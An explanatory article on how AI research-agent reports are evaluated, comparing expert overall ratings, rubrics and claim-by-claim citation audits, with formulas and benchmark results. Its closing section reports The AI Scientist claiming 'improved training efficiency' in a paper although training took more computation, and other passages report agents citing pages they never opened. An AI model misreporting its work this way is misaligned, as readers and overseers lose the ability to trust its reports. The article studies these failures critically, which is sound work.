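# Overall quality ratings and claim-by-claim audits of AI research reports

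## How AI research reports are scored

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Commercial examples include ChatGPT Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research, Claude Research and Kimi Researcher. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop that these systems increasingly share: plan the search, retrieve sources, read them, update, and synthesize the result. The tools can be very simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses three: search, which returns titles, addresses and snippets; fetch, which returns a page's full text; and stop. The language model then writes the report from the question and the fetched pages.

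The finished report has headings, paragraphs and often tables, with links from individual sentences to web pages. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four products for *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. Average length ranged from about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) for Perplexity to about 9,200 for Gemini, and the average number of claims paired with a source ranged from 25 to 117. A reader can judge a report as a whole or claim by claim.

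### Overall ratings

An overall rating, also called a holistic rating, is one judgement of a whole report. It comes from a human expert or an LLM judge (a language model that grades reports).

The simplest score is a grade on a scale. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with expertise in the topic graded each report on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and then on overall performance, with only basic criteria to guide them. Fan and colleagues had an LLM judge grade reports from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including "overall quality", and justify every grade. They adjusted the judge's instructions by hand until its grades came close to the average of three experts on 120 reports. Its quality grades still differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.72 points, which is more than the 0.61 points between the best and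 worst of the four products on overall quality. Averaging over a hundred reports removes some of this error, so a grade for a single report deserves less confidence than an average.

LLM judges also tend to hand out uniformly high grades when they see one report at a time. Du and colleagues therefore had the judge read each report beside a reference report on the same task and score both against the same weighted criteria. The final score is a ratio:

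score = points for the report ÷ (points for the report + points for the reference)

A score of 0.5, or 50 out of 100, means the two reports are equally good. Gemini Deep Research scored 48.88 out of 100, so it nearly tied with the reference. The score does not measure the share of answers it got right.

Readers can also compare reports instead of grading them. In a blind comparison, the reader sees two reports on the same question without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method for literature reviews, with 105 researchers who had experience writing AI papers and were matched to topics they knew. They saw the two drafts side by side in random order and answered five questions about each pair, on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research, and overall usefulness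 as a starting point. For each question they could answer "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad". Without the last option, a draft could win even when neither was good.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to thousands of choices. The model estimates a strength for each system, and the difference between two strengths predicts which system wins. They expressed these strengths as Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. Human-written reviews had a rating of about 1,669 for overall usefulness, and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, had about 1,449. On the conventional Elo scale, where the weaker side's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400)), this 220-point gap implies that experts would prefer the AI draft about 22 percent of the time.

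LLM judges can make the same choice. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 pairs of full reports, and its preference matched the human one in 67 of 80 cases. Such a judge may favour whichever report comes first, so Wu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders in their own, more detailed protocol. The winner changed in about 6.5 percent of the judgements.

A third kind of overall rating is the weighted rubric score. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 of them for 101 questions. Each criterion carries a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of +4 or +5 marks something without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, and negative weights mark faults, such as a factual mistake or a digression. An LLM judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5)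 or not at all (0), and the score is

score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with weight −4. If a report fully satisfies the first criterion, partly satisfies the second, misses the third and has the fault, it scores (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) ÷ 10, or 25 percent. Without the fault, it would score 65 percent. The best product that Sharma and colleagues tested scored 67.7 percent.

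The wording and the scale both affect how well an LLM judge can substitute for a person. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only the verdicts "satisfied" and "not satisfied", agreement between the judges and human experts was 0.72 to 0.76 in macro-F1, which weighs each kind of verdict equally and has a maximum of 1. Allowing partial credit lowered agreement by almost 0.2.

Rubrics and claim audits both assess a report item by item, but they take their items from different places. A rubric's criteria come from the question and describe what a good answer should cover, while an audit checks claims taken from the report itself. A report on a medical treatment can therefore lose marks under a rubric for never mentioning side effects, while most of its individual facts may match no criterion. Many rubrics also include a few criteria on accuracy or use of sources, so the two methods overlap somewhat.

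### The steps of a claim audit

A claim audit splits a report into checkable statements and gives a verdict on each.

The auditor, now usually a language model, first extracts the report's claims, which requires deciding what counts as one claim. Some audits simply count each sentence, but a sentence such as "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, and each may have its own citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits sentences into smaller claims, and its human annotators found about seven per paragraph. The choice affects the score. If one of three facts in a sentence is wrong, an audit that counts facts records two successes and one failure, while an audit that counts sentences records one failure under the rule used in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). Du and colleagues also merge duplicates, so that a report earns no extra credit for repeating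 one fact from one source.

Auditors drop statements that nobody could check, such as opinions, rhetorical flourishes and vague speculation, along with sentences about the report's own structure. They differ on what else to leave out. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, kept every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs the checker to skip minor sentences and concentrate on numbers, dates, events, places and people. Huang and colleagues found that a report may contain hundreds of claims and that a hard one can take hours to settle, so they sampled 40 claims per report, weighted towards those that were central to the argument or likely to be wrong.

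To find evidence for a claim, an auditor can check only the sources the report cites or search anywhere. Cited sources are not always available. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not retrieve about 15 percent of the web addresses because of paywalls and dead links, and left those sources out of the calculations that needed their text. When a claim has no citation, Han and colleagues trace it back to earlier sentences. For example, if one sentence gives a solar cell's efficiency, with a citation, and the next explains the figure by the cell's layered materials, the second sentence inherits the citation, and the auditor checks whether the source covers it too.

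Claim-by-claim audits differ in the verdicts they use. Du and colleagues use two, support and no support. Fan and colleagues score full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. Audits that search widely need labels for whether a claim is true and for when the answer is unknown. *DeepResearchEval*, for example, uses "right", "wrong" and "unknown". *OpenFC* (2026), which checks claims by open search, separates a lack of evidence from a conflict between credible sources. Huang and colleagues label both "inconclusive".

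**Compute a share.** The audit score is the number of claims or citations that pass, divided by the number that the auditor counted.

Auditors use the same words in different ways, so this section defines three terms. A *supported claim* is one that its cited source backs up, whether or not the source is right. A *true claim* is one that the best available evidence backs up, whatever the report cites. An *unverifiable claim* is one for which the checker searches and finds no evidence for or against. Opinions don't count as unverifiable claims, because auditors exclude them before searching. Huang and colleagues label a claim "supported" only when no equally credible source contradicts it, so their meaning is closer to "true".

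A source can support a claim that is false, even when nobody has misread the source. Huang and colleagues rechecked an older set of scientific claims, including the claim that medication for attention deficit disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study cited as evidence found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. An auditor who opens only the first study will pass the claim, while one who searches the later literature may well not.

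### Citation precision and citation recall

Two formulas are the usual way to score support, and both come from the audit of search engines by Liu and colleagues:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = checkable statements that their citations fully support ÷ all checkable statements

Precision falls when a report cites a page that doesn't support the statement. Recall falls when a statement has inadequate citations or none. A report can therefore have high recall and low precision if it cites many irrelevant pages alongside the ones that support its statements. Liu and colleagues give an example with three statements and eight citations. All three statements are fully supported, so recall is 3/3, but only three of the eight citations contribute to that support, so precision is 3/8.

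Sometimes two sources support a statement only when taken together. For example, a report might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each half. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct in this case. They count a partial citation as incorrect if the sources together don't support the whole statement, or if another citation already supports all of it. They also combine precision and recall into a single score, citation F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

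Later audits use different names for some of these measures. "Citation accuracy", in both *DeepResearch Bench* and *DeepTRACE*, is a form of precision. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure "citation thoroughness", which resembles recall but has a different denominator. They count every pairing of a statement with a listed source that supports it, then calculate the share of those pairings that the report cites. A report can therefore lose points for citing only one of two listed sources that support a statement.

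### One report, several scores

Take a short report with ten checkable claims. Eight carry one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim.

| Claims | Citation | Does the citation support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | one each | yes | yes, if the sources are right |
| 7 | one | no | yes |
| 8 | one | no | no |
| 9 and 10 | none | no citation to check | yes |

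Claim 7 might give the correct opening year of a railway but link to a page that doesn't mention it. Claim 8 might give the wrong year for another railway and link to a page that doesn't give the opening year either.

Citation precision is 6/8, or 75 percent. Citation recall is 6/10, or 60 percent, because it also counts the two uncited claims. Citation F1 is about 67 percent. Nine of the ten claims, or 90 percent, are true. On Fan and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the average is (6 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.5, if the two failed citations offer no support at all.

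Small changes in the facts or the auditor's rules affect some of these numbers but not others. If the source for claim 1 is wrong and the claim is false, truth drops to 8/10, but precision and recall don't change. If claim 9 rests on the source that the report cited for claim 3, an auditor who traces citations back will find seven supported claims instead of six. If the auditor finds no evidence for or against claim 10, truth becomes 8/10 or 8/9, depending on whether an unverifiable claim counts against the report or is excluded.

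A report's overall quality rating is separate from the audit of its claims, and often doesn't match it. Whatever the audit finds, an expert might consider the report the clearest account of the subject available, or might notice that its claims miss the point of the question. Among the four research agents that Du and colleagues compared, Gemini and OpenAI had the highest quality scores but the lowest citation accuracy, at 81 and 78 percent. Perplexity had the most accurate citations, at 90 percent, but came third on quality. Four products are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone choosing between them would have had to decide which measure mattered more.

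Researchers differ on whether to trust a report's overall quality rating, its claim-by-claim audit, or both. Zhao and colleagues favour the overall rating for literature reviews, because much of a review's value lies in how it organises a field and which gaps it identifies, and a checker can't look up the right answer to either. Others trust the audit, because good organisation is little use to a reader who acts on a false claim. A third view is to keep both scores and not substitute one for the other, much as Du and colleagues report quality and citation accuracy in separate columns without adding them up.

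## The case for experts' overall judgement

People who trust the overall rating think a report is good if it helps readers decide, write or understand what they needed to when they asked the question. How much it helps depends on features that no single sentence has: which findings come first, which ones the writer groups together or contrasts, how much space each one gets, and what the writer leaves out.

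A claim audit measures the share of a report's claims that are true, so it doesn't account for their order or emphasis, or for what the report leaves out. Shuffling a good report's paragraphs would make it harder to read but wouldn't change its score. Or suppose two reports on a new drug contain the same fifty true sentences, but one opens with the trial that found liver damage and the other mentions that trial near the end. Their audit scores are identical, but a doctor with ten minutes to decide on a prescription is much better off with the first report.

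The argument fits literature reviews especially well, because a list of correct findings may not deepen anyone's understanding. *The scope of health professions education requires complementary and diverse approaches* contrasts reviews that aggregate data with narrative reviews, which interpret and criticise a body of work. It quotes Greenhalgh and colleagues, who wrote that the key contribution of a narrative review is "deepening understanding".

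A critic can reply that structure and emphasis could also be items on a list, as they are in rubrics. Medical educators have long had this argument about practical exam stations, where examiners score trainee doctors with either checklists or rating scales. Many believed that only rating scales pick up growing expertise. Wood and Pugh tested this on hospital residents in their first four years of training, using results from 27 stations. The ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not at only one station, and the two rose equally at 13. A list can therefore capture a good deal of expertise. But an examiner who writes a checklist for a station knows what task the trainee will face. An expert assessing a review of an unfamiliar topic first has to decide what matters, which is itself a judgement about the whole.

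Supporters of overall judgement often prefer comparisons to grades. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, identify two reasons advocates give: people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on a scale, and many comparisons together capture a group of experts' shared view. They also point out that the technique has spread to high-stakes exams with relatively little research to support it. Comparative judgement is now also common in AI evaluation. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on AI answers to questions about scientific literature.

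### LitReview Arena

Zhao and colleagues built LitReview Arena to find out whether AI-written literature reviews are useful to researchers, instead of only checking them for the right keywords or citations. To get topics that researchers recognise as important, they drew from a pool of more than 3,000 surveys of AI research, each with over 50 citations. The 105 experts listed their own publications and the papers they knew best so that the team could match them to topics. The team warned them against rewarding fluent prose, long reference lists or generic remarks about future work. The experts made about 3,000 blind judgements, each covering the same five questions, and explained their choices in writing.

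Experts usually preferred the human draft to the AI draft on overall utility. Of the 904 matches in which the expert named a winner, the AI draft won 208, or 23 percent. That figure pools the AI systems and leaves out ties and pairs in which both drafts were bad. Zhao and colleagues don't say who wrote the human drafts or how long the work took, so it is hard to know how high a standard the AI systems had to meet.

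The table below shows the human drafts' lead in rating points, first over GPT-5.2 and then over the average of the four research agents tested, which include GPT-5.2.

| Question | Human lead over GPT-5.2 | Human lead over average agent | Rank correlation with overall utility | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 155 | 649 | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| Claim support | 29 | 438 | 0.96 | 0.556 |
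| Structure | 180 | 361 | 0.99 | 0.639 |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 361 | 0.96 | 0.556 |
| Overall utility | 220 | 487 | – | 0.861 |

GPT-5.2 trailed the human drafts by only 29 points on claim support. On the conventional Elo scale, experts would pick its draft as the better supported one about 46 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for overall utility. Experts therefore preferred the human drafts mostly for reasons other than an impression that they had better support.

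GPT-5.2 was furthest behind on structure and research suggestions. The average agent was furthest behind on the same two qualities in a pilot study on biology topics, but on the AI topics it was furthest behind on coverage. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems mainly lack synthesis therefore fits the best system they tested better than it fits research agents in general.

They also looked at which qualities go with overall usefulness. For each question they ranked the nine AI systems and the human drafts, then compared that ranking with the one for overall utility, using Spearman's rank correlation:

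ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of entries in the ranking (ten) and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.99 for structure, 0.96 for research suggestions and 0.90 for coverage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends less on the number of citations than on coherent concepts and non-trivial ideas for future work. They report no correlation for claim support. The 0.96 in the table was calculated separately by applying the same formula to their published ratings, and it equals the correlation for research suggestions.

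These differences are small. In a ranking of ten, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by about 0.012. The structure ranking differs from the overall utility ranking by one such swap, and the rankings for research suggestions and claim support each differ from it by three. Systems that do well on one question tend to do well on all of them, so the correlations can't be used to tell what experts care about most.

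Zhao and colleagues describe two comparisons in detail, and in both the better-structured draft lost overall. In the first, on metrics for validating medical image analysis, the expert preferred the less organised draft because it was broader and connected the choice of metric to clinical risks. In the second, on the brain's dopamine reward system, the expert faulted the better-structured draft's coverage because it didn't explain that the field still has no unified account of the dopamine circuit. A draft could have that gap even if every sentence in it were true. The two cases are poor evidence that structure determines experts' overall preferences, but they do show experts valuing things that a claim audit doesn't measure.

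### How far the experts agreed

Experts agreed with each other far more on overall utility (0.861) than on claim support (0.556). Complete agreement would be 1, and two people choosing between A and B by coin toss would agree about half the time. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, but all five of their agreement figures match multiples of 1/36 (31/36 for overall utility and 20/36 for claim support), so there may have been as few as 36. Even then, a gap of 11 comparisons would be unlikely to arise by chance.

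Someone who trusts overall ratings can argue that if experts agree on which draft is more useful, but not on which one backs up its claims better, then the overall judgement is the more reliable measurement. Experts may agree more on the whole than on most of its parts because errors in the parts can cancel out, much as the total mark in an exam is usually more reliable than the mark for one question.

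A critic can take the same numbers to mean that readers were guessing about support. For "claim support" in LitReview Arena, experts answered one question about which draft more reliably grounds its key claims in the cited literature. They could open the cited papers but didn't have to check a set number of claims or record a verdict on each, so their answers are impressions rather than audits. If they couldn't tell which draft had better support, actual support can't have weighed heavily in their overall preference. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since two experts can prefer the same draft and both overlook the same false claim.

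The critic's reading is partly convincing, but experts agreed no more on research suggestions than on claim support, and only a little more on structure. People cite research suggestions and structure when they argue for overall judgement. Experts may well recognise a useful review, but they are much less consistent about what makes it useful.

### OpenScholar

Human writers did much worse against OpenScholar, an open-source system that answers research questions using a collection of 45 million scientific papers. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it, and *Nature* published their study in February 2026. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by subject experts 51 percent of the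 time. The figure was 70 percent when the team combined OpenScholar's search and citation methods with GPT-4o, a much larger model, but only 32 percent for GPT-4o alone.

Length is part of the explanation. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the human answers averaged 424. The study attributes the preference mainly to "greater breadth and depth of information". Asai wrote in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (2024), an earlier account of the project, that each human answer took a scientist about an hour. A longer answer can easily cover more than a few hundred words written in an hour. This may largely explain why human writers won easily in LitReview Arena but roughly tied here, although the tasks and the AI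 systems also differed. A preference score depends on what the answer is compared with, so "better than an expert" could mean better than an expert's quick answer.

GPT-4o's poor result is harder to interpret. The team found that it made up 78 to 90 percent of its research citations, which should have ruled it out for anyone who checked them. But the study attributes the poor result to gaps in the information GPT-4o covered, so experts may have marked it down more for leaving things out than for being unreliable.

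OpenScholar's developers used both preferences and automatic scores for correctness, coverage and citations, including citation F1. Asai writes that long answers in expert fields are difficult to evaluate, and that the team brought in scientists to test the system under realistic conditions. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving six of the OpenScholar researchers, gives fuller reasons. A research question often has no single correct answer, which makes an absolute score hard to defend. Experts who only choose between reports don't need to learn and apply a precise definition of every criterion, and they can notice small differences that a fixed scale would miss.

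### Ranking systems and judging single reports

The same study shows that experts' preferences are less informative when systems are close in quality. Hwang and colleagues had five experts read reports on computer science questions, three at a time, and rank them by their own standards. The two experts who ranked each set agreed on 55.0 percent of the pairs, or 82.9 percent when ties were treated more leniently. Agreement was higher when the team looked only at systems of clearly different quality. That probably explains some of the high agreement in LitReview Arena, where overall ratings ranged from about 400 to about 1,669 and many pairs must have been easy to judge.

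Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' rankings with an automatic score that averages four measures: coverage of the necessary points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. The average matched the experts' preferences in 51.6 percent of pairs, and no single measure matched more than 47.3 percent. This fits the idea that experts respond to several qualities at once. But the experts weighed those qualities differently. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on relevance and on whether citations fully supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences work well for ranking systems over many reports but poorly for assessing a single report or quality.

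More comparisons would help. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from a range of disciplines and found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, which compared each report with two others. At that pace, ten comparisons for one report would take about four hours of expert time. One expert's opinion after one reading is much weaker evidence than the rankings in LitReview Arena.

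This cost is the main reason to use an LLM judge instead. To test one, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answer the same five questions about 500 of their comparisons. Its ranking for overall utility correlated with the experts' ranking at only 0.467. It put the human drafts near the bottom, at 310 points, and GPT-5.2 at the top, at 2,490. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, made the same choices as Qwen about 75 percent of the time, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to both models favoring polished, machine-like prose.

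They then built LitJudge, which gives the judge examples to consult before it decides. These include past comparisons of drafts with a similar structure or on similar topics, and research gaps taken from human-written reviews. Qwen's correlation with the experts rose to 0.792. Some of the original problem was specific to Qwen, since GPT-5.4 reached 0.770 without examples and 0.952 with them. A judge that learns from experts' preferences can also pick up their blind spots. Zhao and colleagues warn that it could favour fashionable topics and mainstream academic styles over unusual but valuable work.

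They recommend LitJudge for developing systems and sorting drafts, not as a replacement for expert review. They also consider the experts' preferences insufficient on their own, and advise combining them with factual checks of claims and citations. They add that fields such as biomedicine and law may need stricter audits.

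## The case for checking every claim

People who put the claim audit first argue that few readers need the whole report. A civil servant may copy one figure into a briefing, or a lawyer may borrow one quotation. The report's structure and emphasis don't matter to someone who sees only that excerpt, but the excerpt still has to be accurate.

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm had to correct a 237-page report for the government after a reader noticed a false reference. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book Rudge had never heard of, which turned out not to exist. The report also cited nonexistent papers and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but maintained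 that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, anyone who had copied the quotation from the report would have repeated a fabrication.

The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about them were made up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) described a similar accusation against another consulting firm, involving as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Such cases make the news because they are embarrassing, so they don't show how often research agents make these errors.

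Errors can also spread within a report, because its conclusions rest on other claims. If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent (0.9⁵). In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn that a single unsupported step can distort an agent's entire investigation.

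*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example. An AI-written report says that a new method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test, up 5.8 points from 52.3 for an older method. Both scores match the records, but they come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer who reruns the new method will get 58.1 again and miss the problem, while an auditor who treats the gain as a separate claim has to check that both scores come from the same version of the test.

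An audit that only counts successes and failures would record two successes and one failure here, even though the failed claim is the one that matters. The argument from false premises therefore supports checking every claim more than it supports averaging the results.

### What polish and citations used to show

Readers once had some reason to treat careful writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They used a detector to find abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. Among recent papers, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were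 LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

Complexity is only a rough stand-in for polish, and the study can't show that LLM use caused the reversal. The data also predate deep research agents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a similar problem with agent-written papers, which it calls "polished mediocrity," where a hastily conceived study can now read as confidently as a genuine contribution.

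A long list of references is no longer evidence that the writer has read many of them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked which pages two models opened while writing 65 reports each. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2 percent. Each model wrote about two-thirds of its reports without opening any cited page. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. An unopened source may still support the claim, because a snippet can contain the fact that a report needs.

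### DeepTRACE

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built DeepTRACE, presented at ICLR 2026, from complaints that experts had made about AI search tools in an earlier study. They tested public search engines and research agents on 303 questions. Debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues, made up 168 of them. One example is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine, and often took several searches to answer.

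DeepTRACE splits each answer into statements and builds two matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The factual-support matrix records which sources support each statement, whether or not it cites them. An LLM judge fills in the support matrix by comparing every statement with the text of every retrievable source. In a sample of 100 checks, the judge's decisions correlated at 0.62 with human labels, so they contain some error.

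This small example combines the two matrices:

| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cited, supports | – | – |
| B | cited | supports | – |
| C | – | – | cited |
| D | – | cited, supports | – |

Two of the four citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 50 percent. Statement B cites the wrong source, but source 2 supports it. No listed source supports statement C. If all four statements are relevant to the question, the share of unsupported statements is 1/4. An auditor who opened only the source cited for each statement would fail both B and C, but wouldn't learn that B needs a different citation and C needs new evidence or deletion.

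The table gives results for the research agents, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, as of August 27, 2025:

| System | Sources per answer | Relevant statements | Unsupported share of relevant statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com Deep Research | 57.2 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
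| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI | 198.61 | 37.15% | 62.85% | 39.33% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40 to 80 percent across systems. The research agents fall within that range except You.com ARI, which is just below it, but GPT-5 with web search scored only 31.4 percent. Even for the best system, about one in five citations led to a source that didn't support the statement. Listing many sources didn't guarantee accurate citations, since You.com ARI listed almost 200 per answer and had the lowest citation accuracy of the research agents.

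Perplexity Deep Research had the highest rate of unsupported statements, at 97.5 percent of those relevant to the question. This is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58 percent. For both figures to be right, nearly all its accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements, which are typically introductions and conclusions. In three rows, including the one for GPT-5 Deep Research, the percentages of relevant statements and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100, which the definitions give no reason to expect. The citation accuracy figures are therefore safer evidence than the exact rates of unsupported statements.

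### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated what a reader can see at a glance from what takes an audit. The team, at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had 14 models write cited reports on research questions drawn from a pool of 130. A program matched each citation to the sentences it covered, and each pair then went through three tests:

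1. The link test checks whether the web address returns a readable page.
2. The relevance test asks an LLM judge whether the page covers the same topic as the claim.
3. The support test asks an LLM judge whether the page bears out the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain.

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94 percent on links and above 80 percent on relevance, but only 39 to 77 percent on support. The three open-source models often failed to produce a cited report. Onweller and colleagues call the support score "factual accuracy", but a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, so a score of 39 percent doesn't mean that 61 percent of the claims were false.

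| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

A reader who clicks on a citation can see within seconds that the page exists and can usually tell its topic from the title. Checking whether the page supports the claim takes longer, because the reader has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim, including any dates, units and conditions. Most readers will do that for a few citations at most. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links and relevant pages may therefore create a false sense of trust.

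Search tools also make the link and relevance tests easy to pass, because they return existing pages on the topic of the query. Rasheed and colleagues explain that many of these tools look for text similar in meaning to the query, and that a study showing a treatment works can resemble one showing it doesn't. They overstate the problem when they call it a fundamental flaw that better models can't fix, since an agent can read a page after finding it, and support scores vary widely between models that search the same web.

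Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search, from a maximum of 2 tool calls to 150. These are the shares of claims that passed the support test:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, with a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92 percent throughout, so a reader who only glanced at the citations would have seen little difference between the best and worst reports.

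Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possibility is that more searching leads a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The starting percentages are also uncertain, because an agent with two tool calls can't cite many pages. GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent, for example, could be 11 claims out of 14. The steady decline for Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence than the exact size of either model's drop.

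Claim-level checks can also show developers which component of a system to fix, which a low overall rating would not. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research agents in which one component searches, another takes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. They compared sampled sentences from each component with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The team then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it passages from the sources instead of another component's notes. Citation recall rose by 5 percent without any loss of report quality.

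### Making claims cheap to check

Agents can write long reports faster than people can check them, and Rasheed and colleagues want developers to design agents to account for this problem. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. In one task, it had to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, and the system's paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened, an effort Rasheed and colleagues compare to doing the research by hand.

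Under one proposal, verifying a report should take far less effort than producing it. A reviewer should need only the report, its cited sources and a provenance graph, which links each claim to the evidence and reasoning behind it. The graph stores excerpts from sources, the agent's inferences and the final claims, with labelled links such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim back to the exact passages it is based on. The agent would check these links while writing and withhold any claim that failed the check.

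Rasheed and colleagues define four measures of how well a report meets this standard:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims
- provenance soundness = citation precision, with a set threshold for how strongly a source must support the claim
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all such conflicts
- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

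A report can cite a supportive study correctly but ignore another study in its own source list that found the opposite. Most citation checks miss this omission, which a check for contradiction transparency covers.

The proposal doesn't quantify "far less," and comparing checking with production is awkward. If an agent writes a report in minutes, even an hour of checking breaks the rule, and faster agents will make it harder to satisfy. A more workable test, which Rasheed and colleagues also mention, is whether a person can verify the report faster than they could redo the work.

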